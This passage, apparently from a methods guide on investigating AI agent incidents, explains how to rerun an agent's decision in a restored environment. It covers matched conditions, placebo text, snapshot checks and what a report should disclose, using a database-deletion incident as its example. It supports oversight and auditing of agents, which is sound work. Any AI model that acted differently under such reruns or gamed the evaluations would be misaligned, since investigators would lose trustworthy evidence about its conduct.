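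### Treat every condition alike

When investigators test causes, every condition they compare should use the same snapshot, stand-ins, model version and token limit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise starting both sides of a comparison from a single restored copy, or checking that separately restored copies are identical. At the start of a test of the wiki warning, the two worlds should differ only in that page. If tools fail at random, the failures should follow the same random sequence in both worlds. It also helps to alternate unchanged and edited runs. If all the unchanged runs happen on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, an update to a hosted model in between could look like an effect of the warning.

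An edit can have effects unrelated to its meaning. For example, adding a warning also makes the page longer. One control Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe is a placebo, which is inert text of the same length. The comparison page could have an equally long note about the office printer instead of the warning.

The apparent source of a statement also affects how models respond to it. In one cited experiment, models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when the identical claim appeared as the model's own thought. If investigators put the warning in a user message in some runs and on the wiki page in others, they would be testing two things at once.

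Treating both conditions the same way doesn't remove an error they share, and most such errors don't cancel out when the conditions are compared. According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), runs that start from one frozen state and differ in one declared factor allow a controlled comparison, but they don't prove causation unless the study also accounts for repeated runs and other possible explanations.

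### What should a report disclose?

A reconstruction can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that getting the same observations and task results before and after a restoration doesn't prove that the environments are completely equivalent, or guarantee that they will behave identically later if they involve outside services or events with their own timing. For example, if a clean-up job was due to start ten minutes after the snapshot and the restoration left it out, a comparison at the moment of restoration would not reveal the omission. Readers of an investigation therefore need to know what the investigators restored and how they checked it.

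*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six things that a record must contain before anyone can properly rerun a decision under changed conditions:

- the exact model version
- the full context, including tool descriptions and any relevant memory
- the sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output can vary
- what any monitoring system could see
- the permissions and policies in force
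- enough detail to recreate the environment and the side effects of its tools

The paper's automated check establishes only that this information is present. A record could pass while naming the wrong revision of the wiki page.

The following is a proposal, not an existing standard. A report could give each restored component its own row, with its source, how investigators checked it, and whether an error in it could change the verdict. For the database incident, part of the table might look like this:

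| Component | Source | Check and result | Could an error change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in db-east | Backup from 02:00, with the log replayed to 10:05 | Row counts compared with that morning's monitoring records: match | Yes, if an agent reads the records |
| Connections to db-east | The recorded response, showing 40 | Same request repeated: match. What was connected: unknown | Yes, if an agent asks what is connected |
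| Wiki page | First 2,000 characters from the log | Reruns with and without the warning: verdict differs | Yes |
| Colleague | Recorded reply, with a language model for new questions | Compared in pairs with the colleague's real messages: judge could tell them apart | Only in runs with a new question |
| Model | The provider's current model of the same name | Exact revision: unknown | Yes |

The report should also give the results of the unchanged reruns as counts, such as 0 deletions in 20, so that readers can work out the uncertainty. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings researchers requested and those the software sent to the provider, along with the rule for handling calls that match nothing in the recording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also count restorations that failed or never reached the intended state. If 15 of 50 restorations crashed, the other 35 may not be typical,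 particularly if the crashes happened when an agent tried to look at db-west.
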